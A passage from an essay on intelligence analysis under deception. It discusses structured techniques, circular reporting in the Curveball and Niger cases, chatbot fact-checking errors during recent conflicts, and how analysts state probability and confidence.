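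Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that analysts who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) were better at judging which information was useful. But the analysts without ACH gave slightly more accurate probabilities, which also came closer to adding up to 100 per cent. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities afterwards to total 100 per cent, then averaging them across analysts, cut the error by 61 per cent.

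The second paper, *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), examined how the same analysts had worked. It found that the trained analysts skipped some of the steps, and that the evidence on confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) was mixed. The ACH group also made less use of the base rates, which is the error that turns 37 per cent into 88 per cent in the border example. Dhami and colleagues note that ACH will depart from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others.

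Other experiments had similar results. Martha Whitesmith gave people an intelligence scenario in 2019 and found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 participants sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real work, and found no advantage from ACH. ACH users also tended to count evidence as support for one hypothesis without considering how well it fitted the other, an error the ACH table is designed to prevent.

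Some tests of ACH have had negative results, but in 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced confirmation bias, though only among participants with no experience of intelligence work. The bias may also be a smaller problem than the method's supporters assume. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the 62 Dutch military analysts it studied did not show the bias.

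Defenders reply that accuracy is only part of the purpose of structured methods. The National Academies list better teamwork and a written record of the reasoning among their aims, and Heuer and Pherson say analysts especially value hearing disagreements early. An experiment on people working alone cannot measure teamwork or early disagreement. RAND, an American research organisation, criticised the agencies for making little effort to test the techniques, but its small review of finished reports found that those using them covered a wider range of outcomes. Defenders can also fairly object that real cases seldom come with stated base rates, and that analysts who skip steps have not tested the method.

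These replies justify keeping the table as a record, but they do not support the claim about accuracy. If trained analysts do not follow a technique properly, it is unlikely to work much better in a crisis.

Stech and Elsässer raise a more specific worry, that ACH can make analysts easier to deceive. In their example, analysts detect krypton gas and conclude that a country is enriching uranium. (Krypton actually points to the reprocessing of spent fuel, but the logic is the same.) The analysts forget to ask how often they would detect krypton even if the country were not enriching uranium, for instance because engineers use the gas to find leaks in pipelines. A government that wanted to look dangerous could therefore deceive them by releasing krypton.

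This criticism is a little unfair to Heuer, whose rows compare each item across hypotheses. But the comparison works only if somebody has thought of the pipelines and given them a column. Stech and Elsässer offer a sensible remedy that takes little work, which is to estimate how probable each item is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and to include a column for "other".

### Language models and structured techniques

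A language model can fill in an ACH table in seconds, without the boredom that can lead human analysts to skip steps. The quality of these tables is largely unknown because few tests have been done.

The most direct study is *Before the Action* (2026), in which 15 models proposed hypotheses for 988 cases, once without help and once with a library of 12 structured techniques to choose from, including analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The researchers scored the hypotheses using head-to-head comparisons and a rubric, and checked the scores against human preferences. The study is useful for the first step of ACH, generating hypotheses, which people are weak at. But because the models chose their own mix of techniques, the results don't show what ACH contributed. A good list of hypotheses is also far from a correct judgment about which one is true.

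*GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool that lets an analyst state two competing judgments and check them against a collection of documents. It evaluates the tool with worked scenarios and expert comments. This evidence can show that the tool meets a need, but not that its users reach better conclusions.

The most worrying result comes from *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), which compared 14 leading models and found that those most often right under neutral conditions were often the easiest to push towards a different conclusion. An analyst who asks a leading question such as "how do we know this was staged?" may therefore get a worse answer from a model that is more accurate under neutral conditions. The study did not test structured techniques, but a table offers little protection, since the model can adjust the numbers in the cells to suit the question. An easy precaution is to run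 the same evidence twice, swapping the two states' names the second time. If the numbers change, and nothing known about the two states justifies it, the model is responding to the names.

None of these studies measured whether using ACH makes a model better at telling staged incidents from real ones. Until someone does, agencies should treat a model's ACH table as a draft for analysts to challenge.

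### Should analysts discount everything?

Anyone who has read about enough fakes may be tempted by this argument:

1. A deceiver could have produced any item of evidence.
2. Evidence that a deceiver could have produced should not change anyone's mind.
3. Therefore no evidence should change anyone's mind.

The first premise is close enough to true. The second is false, because what a deceiver could do is not necessarily likely. Evidence becomes worthless only when it is as probable under the false hypothesis as under the true one.

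The seismic record is 14 times as probable if the accused state attacked as it is if there was no attack (0.7 / 0.05). If there is a 10 per cent chance that a deceiver controls the station and would report explosions whether or not there was an attack, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.145, and the ratio falls to 5. The record is then weaker but still good evidence. If the chance of control is 50 per cent, the ratio is only 1.6, and the analyst might as well ignore the station. An analyst therefore needs a reason to think that deception through a particular channel is probable before discarding an item from it.

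Distrusting all the evidence also biases analysts. Heuer (1981) argues that they fall back on what they already believed, and that the items they dismiss as planted will almost certainly be the ones that do not fit those beliefs. He cites Barton Whaley's study of ten cases in which an enemy's attack plans leaked. The other side believed all five sets of fabricated plans and rejected four of the five genuine sets as fabrications. Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate, but suspicion plainly did not help. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence made a similar mistake when it judged that Egyptian President Anwar Sadat's sincere offer to visit Jerusalem was probably cover for an attack.

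Ordinary people make a similar mistake in experiments. In *Deception in evidential reasoning*, Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019) asked 180 people in Britain to imagine two usually reliable police inspectors reporting on whether a suspect was a mob hitman. In the scenario, there was a 10 per cent chance that the suspect was a hitman. There was also a 10 per cent chance that both inspectors worked for the mob, in which case they would know the truth and always lie.

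If both inspectors say that the suspect is not the hitman, as honest inspectors most likely would, the chance that they are corrupt should fall. On the experiment's figures, it should drop from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, but participants raised their estimates. If the inspectors contradict each other, they cannot both be lying, so the chance should be zero, but participants put it at 25 per cent on average. They were better at judging the direction of change once the experiment introduced independent witnesses. Real deceivers are less predictable and may tell the truth for months to earn trust, so an expected report from a suspect source is less reassuring than it was in the experiment.

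A better argument for suspicion is Heuer's point that good deceptions leave no obvious trace. Even so, a failed search for deception should lower suspicion if it had a fair chance of succeeding. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of staging at 10 per cent, then runs checks that would expose six in ten staged attacks. If the checks find nothing, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Anyone who treats the lack of evidence only as a sign of the deceivers' skill has made the hypothesis impossible to test. Heuer (1981) calls deception, once assumed, "almost immune to disconfirmation".

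An AI tool should raise the deception hypothesis without being asked when it finds something specific that is much more likely if somebody staged the event, such as a video file created before the attack it shows, or the nine-minute casualty count. It should state what it observed, who would have had to do what to stage the event, and any innocent explanation.

The tool should also raise other explanations, even without a sign of deception, when someone is about to make a decision that is hard to reverse and all the evidence comes through a party that stands to gain. In the border example, it should do so when a minister who has only the accuser's video is considering air strikes. Without suggesting that anyone is lying, it can point out that the video would look much the same if the accuser had staged the attack or a third party had carried it out, and that the time of the first television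 report might help distinguish between these possibilities.

Otherwise, the tool should not raise the possibility of staging, even if fakes are common or the accuser has a bad reputation. If an analyst asks about staging, the tool should give the evidence for and against it and identify which missing item would change the answer most.

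## How one false report comes to look like many

The border-post calculation in the last section treated each item of evidence as independent. A tool's statement that "five reports confirm the attack" is based on the same assumption, which is often wrong.

Two reports of a claim are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, knowing the content of one doesn't help us predict the content of the other. Reports from two guards who watched the shelling from separate towers are roughly independent. If a newspaper interviewed one of the guards, its story is not independent of that guard's report, even if the two accounts look very different.

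Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that the neighbour shelled the post at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 4.

- One report: 1/4 × 4 = 1, or 50 per cent
- Three independent reports: 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, or 94 per cent
- Three copies of one report: 1/4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1, or 50 per cent

The copies have a likelihood ratio of 1 because an outlet that reprints a report will do so whether or not the report is true. An analyst who mistakes the copies for separate witnesses will be nearly certain of a claim that is as likely to be false as true.

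Often the analyst doesn't know whether a later report is a copy. Suppose an independent source would report the shelling 80 per cent of the time if it happened and 20 per cent of the time if it did not. If *c* is the chance that a later report merely copies an earlier one, then:

likelihood ratio of a later report = (*c* + 0.8(1 − *c*)) / (*c* + 0.2(1 − *c*))

| Chance that each later report is a copy | Probability after three reports |
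|---|---|
| 0% | 94% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% |

Circular reporting occurs when several reports seem independent but come from one source. Everyone who repeats the report can be honest, since only the first person has to be lying or mistaken. Witnesses who don't copy each other can still give accounts that aren't independent, for instance if they all watched the same video before they were interviewed. Choosing only the reports that agree also creates false agreement, as an NSA officer did in the Gulf of Tonkin chronology.

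### Curveball: almost a hundred reports from one man

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint judgment for policymakers on Iraq's weapons, called a National Intelligence Estimate. They stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a commission that President George W. Bush appointed, traces the error mainly to one source, codenamed Curveball.

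Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer who said that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile factories. A German intelligence service handled him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The service questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports based on his information between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let American officers question him directly.

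The DIA branch responsible for human sources did not try to check Curveball's honesty. It regarded itself as a "conduit" and left the checking to the analysts who read his reports. But the analysts could judge only whether his story was plausible and consistent, and that test would not expose a competent liar.

The number of reports was weak evidence of honesty. An honest engineer would have kept answering questions, but so would someone inventing answers to get asylum, which the CIA later thought was Curveball's motive. The details were potentially more useful because people could check them, and some checked out. The buildings he described existed, and American contractors found that his design for a mobile factory worked. A CIA manager objected in December 2002 that such details showed only that Curveball had been to the places, and that some of his knowledge could have come from published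 material. This was a good objection, because a fabricator who knew the buildings would have described them just as accurately.

Satellite images from 2001 should also have counted heavily against him, because they showed a wall across the path that the trailers supposedly used at one site. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

The agencies thought that three other people had corroborated Curveball's account.

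| Source | Reports on mobile factories | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | The CIA recalled them as fabricated in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | One, in June 2001 | He contradicted it in October 2003, but nobody recalled it |
| A source linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | One | The DIA declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall the report |
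| A fourth source | One | A foreign service would not reveal who had supplied the information |

The estimate attributed its judgment to multiple sources. This was true, but it hid how much the judgment depended on one man, and that the agencies had already declared another source, the exile group's, a fabricator. His reporting was back in finished intelligence by July 2002, two months after the DIA's warning. Nobody had attached the warning to his original report, so analysts had to remember it and recognise which reports came from him.

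Agreement among foreign services was not independent confirmation either. At a meeting in 2001, all the participating services judged Curveball's core reporting reliable, but they were judging the same man's story. Counting the services in favour would also have missed two later warnings. In April 2002, one of them told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, while officially continuing to support his reporting. That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a representative of the service handling Curveball said privately that he might be a fabricator, but that the service would deny this in public.

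Meanwhile, the agencies' wording became more certain. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but added that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents. In September 2002 CIA Director George Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production.

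Curveball's reports of germ weapons also changed the minds of some analysts who had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a chemical weapons programme. They reasoned that a country hiding germ weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The commission calls this "layering", building one judgment on another without carrying over the doubts about the first. It also found that a daily "drumbeat" of items in the president's briefing seemed to confirm a story even when every item came from one source. A senior reader's questions could make this worse, because the answers went out as further items.

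On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile factories to the UN Security Council. Nobody had told him about the doubts. The CIA division chief recalled warning Tenet and Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, but neither remembered a warning. The commission could not determine who was right, but it found that criticism of Curveball became milder when people wrote it down and as it moved up the agency.

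After the invasion, troops found two suspicious trailers. Curveball looked at photographs of them and said some parts were like those in the factories he had described. The CIA then cited the trailers as evidence of a germ-weapons programme, so Curveball had helped to check his own story. The trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Travel records later confirmed that Curveball had been outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have been at the scene of a fatal production accident.

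Curveball's claims may also have grown as others repeated them. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, five senior German officials say that he never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else do so. This is hard to reconcile with his story about the accident, and the Germans had their own reputation to protect. Neither version justified telling the Security Council that the factories existed.

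### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign service gave the CIA three reports that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. One included the supposed "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* attributes the reporting to the Italian government. The CIA eventually concluded that the reporting came from forged documents, so all three reports rested on one forgery.

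The CIA already knew that in 1999 Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican had been arranging a visit to Niger, and one of the new reports mentioned the visit. But a forger who had heard about the trip would naturally have built the story around it, so the match was only weak evidence of a sale.

In September 2002 the British government said publicly that Iraq had sought "significant quantities of uranium from Africa". President Bush cited the British in his State of the Union address in January 2003. White House and CIA officials had preferred the British version because it was already public, while the American intelligence was classified. Listeners had no way of knowing this, and could reasonably have thought that the British had confirmed what American agencies already believed.

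Whether the British had independent evidence is still disputed. An official British inquiry under Lord Butler found that the government had credible intelligence from several different sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium*. But in the same newspaper's *French Told CIA of Bogus Intelligence*, a French official said French experts saw "no backup" for the claim. American agencies could not settle the matter because a foreign service said it had corroboration but refused to identify the source.

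The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, saw that the documents were forged as soon as it examined them. They had faulty letterheads and forged signatures, and they referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", though that date was a Friday. In March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic" (Carnegie Endowment, 2004).

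The CIA could have found this out months earlier. An Italian journalist gave the papers to the American embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002, but the CIA officers who received them kept no copies. The State Department's intelligence bureau expressed serious doubts that month, but in mid-January 2003 CIA analysts still cited attempts to buy African uranium without mentioning those doubts. The agency recalled its three reports in April, after the invasion began.

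As with the fake radar picture from Qatar, the forgery did not show that the wider claim was false, because Iraq could have sought uranium without signing the forged agreement. *Niger Conclusions*, part of a Senate inquiry, found that until the documents reached analysts in October 2002, it was reasonable for them to think that Iraq may have been seeking uranium. But in June 2003, with the documents discredited, the CIA no longer thought it had enough other reporting to conclude that Iraq had done so.

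The 2002 estimate's phrase "most agencies believe" also concealed a conflict between the agencies' reasons. The CIA and DIA based their belief that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme on its purchase of aluminium tubes, which they thought were for enriching uranium. The Department of Energy rejected that explanation of the tubes but reached the same conclusion, partly from the Niger reports, which no other agency relied on in the estimate. Each side doubted the other's main evidence. Similarly, the accounts and chatbots that called the Minab photograph false gave contradictory reasons.

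### One chatbot, 312 answers

AI assistants can make a weak claim look well supported much faster than an intelligence bureaucracy can. The clearest measurements come from *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), for which DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, collected roughly 130,000 posts about the war that Grok published between 12 and 15 June 2025.

An AI-generated video supposedly showing Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion airport in ruins drew more than 6.8 million views. The person who posted it challenged viewers to check it with Grok, which replied to that person that the video was "likely fabricated." Other users kept asking, and Grok posted 312 responses.

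Before X displayed a community note, a correction written by users, 31 per cent of Grok's replies confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The figure is 34 per cent if it includes replies that placed the damage at another airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. Some replies also reported the text "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, although its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

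If each reply had a 31 per cent chance of confirming the damage, someone who asked three times would have a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one confirmation. They could then quote it and ignore the other answers, without anyone having lied.

Grok began citing the community note within about a minute of its appearance, and used it in 67 replies to explain that the video was not authentic. This made its replies more accurate, though a few still called the footage real. But all 67 replies relied on the same note, so they amounted to a single correction. If the note had been wrong, Grok might have spread the error just as quickly.

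### When true news supports a false picture

A second AI-generated video showed buildings collapsing after a supposed Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. Grok repeatedly labeled it real, citing reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports were accurate, but they covered the strikes in general, not the video.

News of a strike on a city should barely change an analyst's opinion of a video that appears to show the damage, because the news is about as likely to accompany a fake video as a real one. A strike makes a real video more likely to exist, but it also gives people a reason to make fake ones, and a sensible forger will choose a city that everyone knows is under attack. A useful source would match something specific in the footage, such as the same collapsed building seen from another street.

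The mistake was still occurring more than a year later. On 24 September 2026 President Trump gave a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping, and a photograph spread online in which Elon Musk seemed to be balancing cutlery on a finger. Somebody had altered a real picture by a Getty photographer. In *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, Novak (2026) describes asking four assistants about the altered image. Grok called it real, on the grounds that the people, clothing and room all matched "the documented event". ChatGPT and Gemini both identified it as fake, and Gemini pointed to the warped cutlery. Microsoft's Copilot answered that there was not enough evidence.

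Gemini looked at the part of the Getty photograph that the forger had changed. Grok mostly checked details the forger had left alone, which would have matched the original in any altered copy.

Taking a vote among AI assistants would not have been a reliable solution. Earlier that month, Novak (2026), in *That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem*, had tested assistants on an AI-generated image of the president with an aide on a golf course. Claude leaned towards calling it a real photograph, partly because of the consistent lighting and correctly formed hands, and Copilot and ChatGPT responded similarly. Like detectors trained on the same images, assistants may share weaknesses, so three matching verdicts may provide little more evidence than one.

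Diplomats can fall for such pictures too. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, shared another fake image from the dinner as "Photo of the year", then deleted the post.

### Neutral questions and leading ones

Full Fact began regularly testing chatbots in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact-check, and again afterwards, its reporters asked a neutrally worded question about the claim to three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5.

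Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 before the fact-checks appeared and six after. A single entry can cover several models, and Full Fact does not state how many questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate from these figures. They do show that neutral wording is not enough to prevent serious mistakes.

ChatGPT took a video-game clip for real footage of Israeli missile defences, while Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated. The most worrying case for an analyst was a clip of a fire near Glasgow's Central Station, which Grok identified as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT named a street in Tel Aviv and said the clip matched footage an Israeli outlet had posted on 26 October 2024. A Gemini model also dated it to October 2024, so models from two companies gave the same wrong month. In a summary, ChatGPT's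 precise reference would have looked like good sourcing.

OpenAI replied that Full Fact had used a developer connection instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. These differences could well have affected the results, but a model that could not access a picture should have reported that instead of identifying it.

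Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. The first objection is partly fair, although several of the errors came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belonged to what Full Fact described as Google's most recent generation. The retest is less reassuring because Full Fact's articles were online by then. In the first hours of a crisis, an analyst needs help judging a new picture, which is much harder than finding a published answer.

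Leading questions are another danger. Novak asked Grok why Musk was holding his silverware like that, which assumes that he was, and Grok explained that it was a "casual, mid-gesture" pose. The question may not have caused the error, since Grok had already called the photograph real. The comparison of 14 models in the last section is better evidence of this danger.

A leading question can also produce false corroboration inside an agency. Suppose five analysts each ask an assistant which of the neighbour's units shelled the border post, and each gets a plausible answer. Their notes will then contain five apparent confirmations that the neighbour did it, all produced by the wording of the question.

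### Repeated copies and planted text

A summary tool can treat repeated copies as wide support, as in the first section's example of five reports about one photograph. Neither DFRLab nor Full Fact varied the number of copies a model could find, so their results do not show how much repetition affects an answer.

There is better evidence that copies are becoming easier to make. *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025), an NPR report published by Michigan Public, describes research by Darren Linvill of Clemson University on a Russian propaganda site. After the site began using ChatGPT to help write articles, it more than doubled its output and remained as persuasive as before. Rewritten articles are also harder to recognise as copies, because they may have hardly any sentences in common.

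A chatbot's answer can become one of the copies. In June 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted a photograph of National Guard members sleeping on a floor. Some people put it into ChatGPT, which labeled it fake. They then accused Newsom of sharing a fabricated image. A team led by the forensic specialist Hany Farid authenticated the photograph. A tool that later searched for opinions about the photograph could have mistaken the many accusers for independent critics.

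Planting a false story so that others will repeat it is much older than AI. In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security service, planted a story in an Indian newspaper claiming that the Pentagon had created the AIDS virus, then used that article to spread the claim through other outlets. The process took years then, but Linvill says it now takes days or even hours.

The newer version of this tactic is meant to mislead machines as well as people. In one of Full Fact's tests, a Gemini model claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. The test shows that a model can treat planted text as a source, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

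Measurements of how often chatbots repeat pro-Russian false claims differ widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims spread by a network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. But NewsGuard's prompts included leading questions and requests for disinformation as well as neutral questions. Later that year a small academic study of four chatbots, led by Maxim Alyukov, found that they repeated false claims of this kind in only 5 per cent of answers and linked to Kremlin-aligned sites in 8 per cent. The researchers concluded that chatbots mostly used such sites when better sources were lacking.

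That result is reassuring for well-covered subjects, but much less so for a border incident. In the first hour after an attack on a remote post, the accuser's version may be the only one online, and a government that staged the attack can have its articles written beforehand.

### Remedies and their limits

Tracing every item to its origin would have helped most in the Iraq cases. The commission found that readers of CIA reports usually could not tell whether a series came from one source repeating a claim or from several people. Giving each source a permanent code number would show the repetition without identifying anyone. This works only if whoever supplies the reports cooperates, and foreign services often will not. When the origin is unknown, a tool should show how much the estimate depends on it. In this section's opening example, three reports could justify any probability from 50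 to 94 per cent, and the tool should not select the higher figure.

Software can also merge copies before it counts them. Identical files have identical hashes, and image matching can find cropped or recompressed versions. Rewritten text is harder, although an unusual phrase or a shared mistake may give it away. Merging can go too far, since two photographers at the same fire will take similar pictures, and a tool that treats them as one has thrown away real corroboration. Analysts therefore need to see what the tool merged and be able to separate it again. An entry for the border post might read:

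> Nineteen articles and posts report the shelling, but all of them rely on one video from the accuser's state television. A foreign seismic station separately recorded explosions at dawn, but neither the video nor the seismic recording establishes who fired.

Neutral questions help keep the analyst's suspicion out of the answer. "What does this video show, and what would count against that?" is better than "Which unit fired?" But Full Fact asked neutral questions and still got dozens of errors. The agency should save the question with the answer, so that later readers can see whether the question assumed the conclusion.

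Running the same question several times can expose an unstable answer. If a chatbot confirms a false video 31 per cent of the time, three independent runs will give conflicting answers about 64 per cent of the time, and the analyst should then not rely on any of them. All three will wrongly confirm the video about 3 per cent of the time. Agreement is harder to interpret because a model can repeat its mistake. Novak asked Grok again whether the dinner photograph was real and got the same wrong answer. Repeated runs come from the same model processing the same picture, so an analyst should never multiply their likelihood ratios as though they came from separate sources.

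Every restated claim should come with its current status, including who first made it, what has been checked, and whether it has been withdrawn. The DIA's warning about the exile group's source failed because the warning and the claim were in separate documents. A good system would attach the warning to the original report and to every summary, briefing and draft that used it. It would also list the judgments that depended on the claim, since recalling Curveball's reports would not by itself have corrected the estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons.

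Even then, a language model may drop the warning when it shortens a text. Software should therefore keep the claim's status in a separate field that the model cannot rewrite, and should not display the claim without it. This doesn't update copies that have already left the system, such as a minister's printed page or a speech, so someone has to contact the people who received them directly.

An AI tool needs to be able to answer "cannot verify". In June 2025, users asked Grok about a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies and found that it consistently said it could not verify the claim. In NPR's tests that month, Claude declined to authenticate images from the war, while ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one picture was not from the conflict but then attributed it to the wrong military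 operation.

An assistant can also stop searching too soon. Copilot found too little evidence to judge the dinner photograph, although the unaltered original was available from Getty. "Cannot verify" is most useful when the tool adds what it tried, such as "searched for an earlier copy and found none", because the analyst can then see which checks remain.

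## Stating likelihood and confidence

After tracing the reports and comparing the explanations, an analyst has to tell a decision-maker how sure to be by stating both likelihood and analytic confidence. Likelihood is the stated probability that a judgment is true. Analytic confidence is how well the evidence and reasoning support the judgment.

Likelihood can be high when confidence is low, and the reverse. Suppose three independent recordings and a site inspection show that shells hit the border post. An analyst could write with high confidence that an accidental fire is very unlikely. The same analyst might judge it likely that the neighbour's regular army, rather than a militia, fired the shells, but have low confidence in that judgment. Its only basis is that the army has done most of the shelling along that border, and nobody has examined the fragments or traced the guns.

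Confidence can indicate how far a probability is likely to move when new evidence arrives. Suppose one person has tested a coin thoroughly and found it fair, while another holds a bent coin and has no idea which way it is biased. Both give heads a 50 per cent chance. If each coin then lands heads nine times in ten tosses, the first person should barely change the estimate. The second, who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, should raise it to (9 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 83 per cent.

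Some combinations of likelihood and confidence make no sense. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper with information up to April 2019, gives the example of an analyst who writes that one country "almost certainly" will invade another, then adds that confidence is low. Arithmetic supports the paper's objection. Today's probability should equal the average of the values the analyst expects it to take later. If it is 97 per cent now and cannot exceed 100, the chance that it will later fall to 60 is at most 3/40, or 7.5 per cent. An analyst who thinks the probability could easily fall that far should not give 97 per cent.

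### The American and British rules

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), divides probability into seven ranges and gives analysts two interchangeable sets of terms for them. Britain's agencies have a similar "probability yardstick".

| US terms | US range | Nearest British term | British range |
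|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
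| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British ranges have gaps between them, which spares analysts from arguing over whether something is 54 or 56 per cent likely. But the two scales can give different impressions of the same number. A 42 per cent chance that a government staged an attack is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. A minister who reads "unlikely" may dismiss the possibility of staging. Analysts can avoid this with no extra effort by putting the number beside the word.

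ICD 203 also bars analysts from combining a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, a rule that came out of years of confusion. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons used "high confidence" without explaining it. The 2007 version of the directive required analysts to state their confidence but didn't define the levels. According to the National Intelligence University, most agencies then agreed on "high", "moderate" and "low" but not on what separated them, and senior readers complained that they could not tell confidence from likelihood. The current directive lists what confidence may be based on, such as source quality and the analyst's knowledge of the topic, but still has no test for choosing between "high" and "moderate". The university's paper suggests that most products default to "moderate", which gives the reader very little information.

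A range would be more useful than a single figure. "Between 16 and 55 per cent" immediately shows how uncertain an estimate is, and the analyst has to work out what could raise or lower it.

ICD 203 requires analysts to describe whatever affects a source's quality and credibility, including its access and motives, the age of the information and possible deception. A companion directive, ICD 206, covers how to do this through citations, short descriptions of each source, and a source summary statement. The statement should give an overall view of the evidence and name the sources that matter most to the key judgments. An honest statement in 2002 would have shown that the judgment about germ factories rested mainly on Curveball.

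The core rules have changed little since 2015. Two technical amendments to ICD 203 strengthened the role of the official who hears complaints about biased analysis and made yearly training compulsory, but left the seven-step scale in place. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still officially listed ICD 203 and ICD 206 in April 2026, with a notice that all such policies were under review. The sourcing rules have changed more. In December 2024, ODNI issued a standard under ICD 206 for citing public and commercial data. ExecutiveGov reported that it covers AI-backed services and replaced a nonpublic 2017 document. Jason Barrett, the agencies' open-source executive, called it the first of several updates in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*.

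Many armed forces and police services also grade reports with a letter and a number. The letter rates the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source nobody can judge. The number rates the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information nobody can judge. An analyst might grade the foreign seismic record of the border explosions A2 and the accuser's video D3.

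It is sensible to grade a source's reliability separately from the information's credibility, because a reliable officer can pass on a forged picture in good faith. The weak point is the top credibility grade, 1, which analysts should give only when the confirming sources are independent. Curveball's reports could have received a 1 because of three people who turned out to confirm almost nothing. The grades are also not probabilities, so a tool has no basis for converting B2 into "80 per cent".

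### Calibration and the Brier score

Analysts, like detectors, are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the statements prove true. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures calibration together with the ability to tell cases apart:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and anyone who always answers "50 per cent" gets 0.25.

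Suppose three analysts estimate the chance that each of ten photographs has a false caption, and later checks find that three of them do.

| Analyst | Stated chance of a false caption | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% for all ten | 0.210 |
| Ben | 75% for four photographs, including the three false ones, and 5% for the other six | 0.077 |
| Carla | 99% for the same four, and 1% for the other six | 0.098 |

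Ben's score is (3 × 0.25² + 1 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.05²) / 10. Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her answers don't help anyone decide which photograph to check. Carla sorted the photographs exactly as well as Ben but got a worse score, almost entirely because she gave one true caption a 99 per cent chance of being false.

Ten photographs are far too few to judge anyone. A bigger obstacle is that scoring requires knowing the truth, which analysts may not learn for decades, as happened after the Gulf of Tonkin. An agency can avoid this wait by slipping items with known answers into the normal workload of its analysts and tools. It would need hundreds of these items and would have to keep replacing them as forgers changed their methods.

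### How well AI models state probabilities

AI models have been overconfident, at least on questions designed to defeat them. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues asked leading models very hard academic questions and had them state their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o got about 3 per cent right, and its stated confidence was off by nearly 90 percentage points on the study's measure. The best-calibrated model in the main comparison was off by more than 70.

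Those models are long out of date, and newer ones can answer far more questions correctly. The test was also unusually hard, because the organisers accepted questions only after leading models had failed them.

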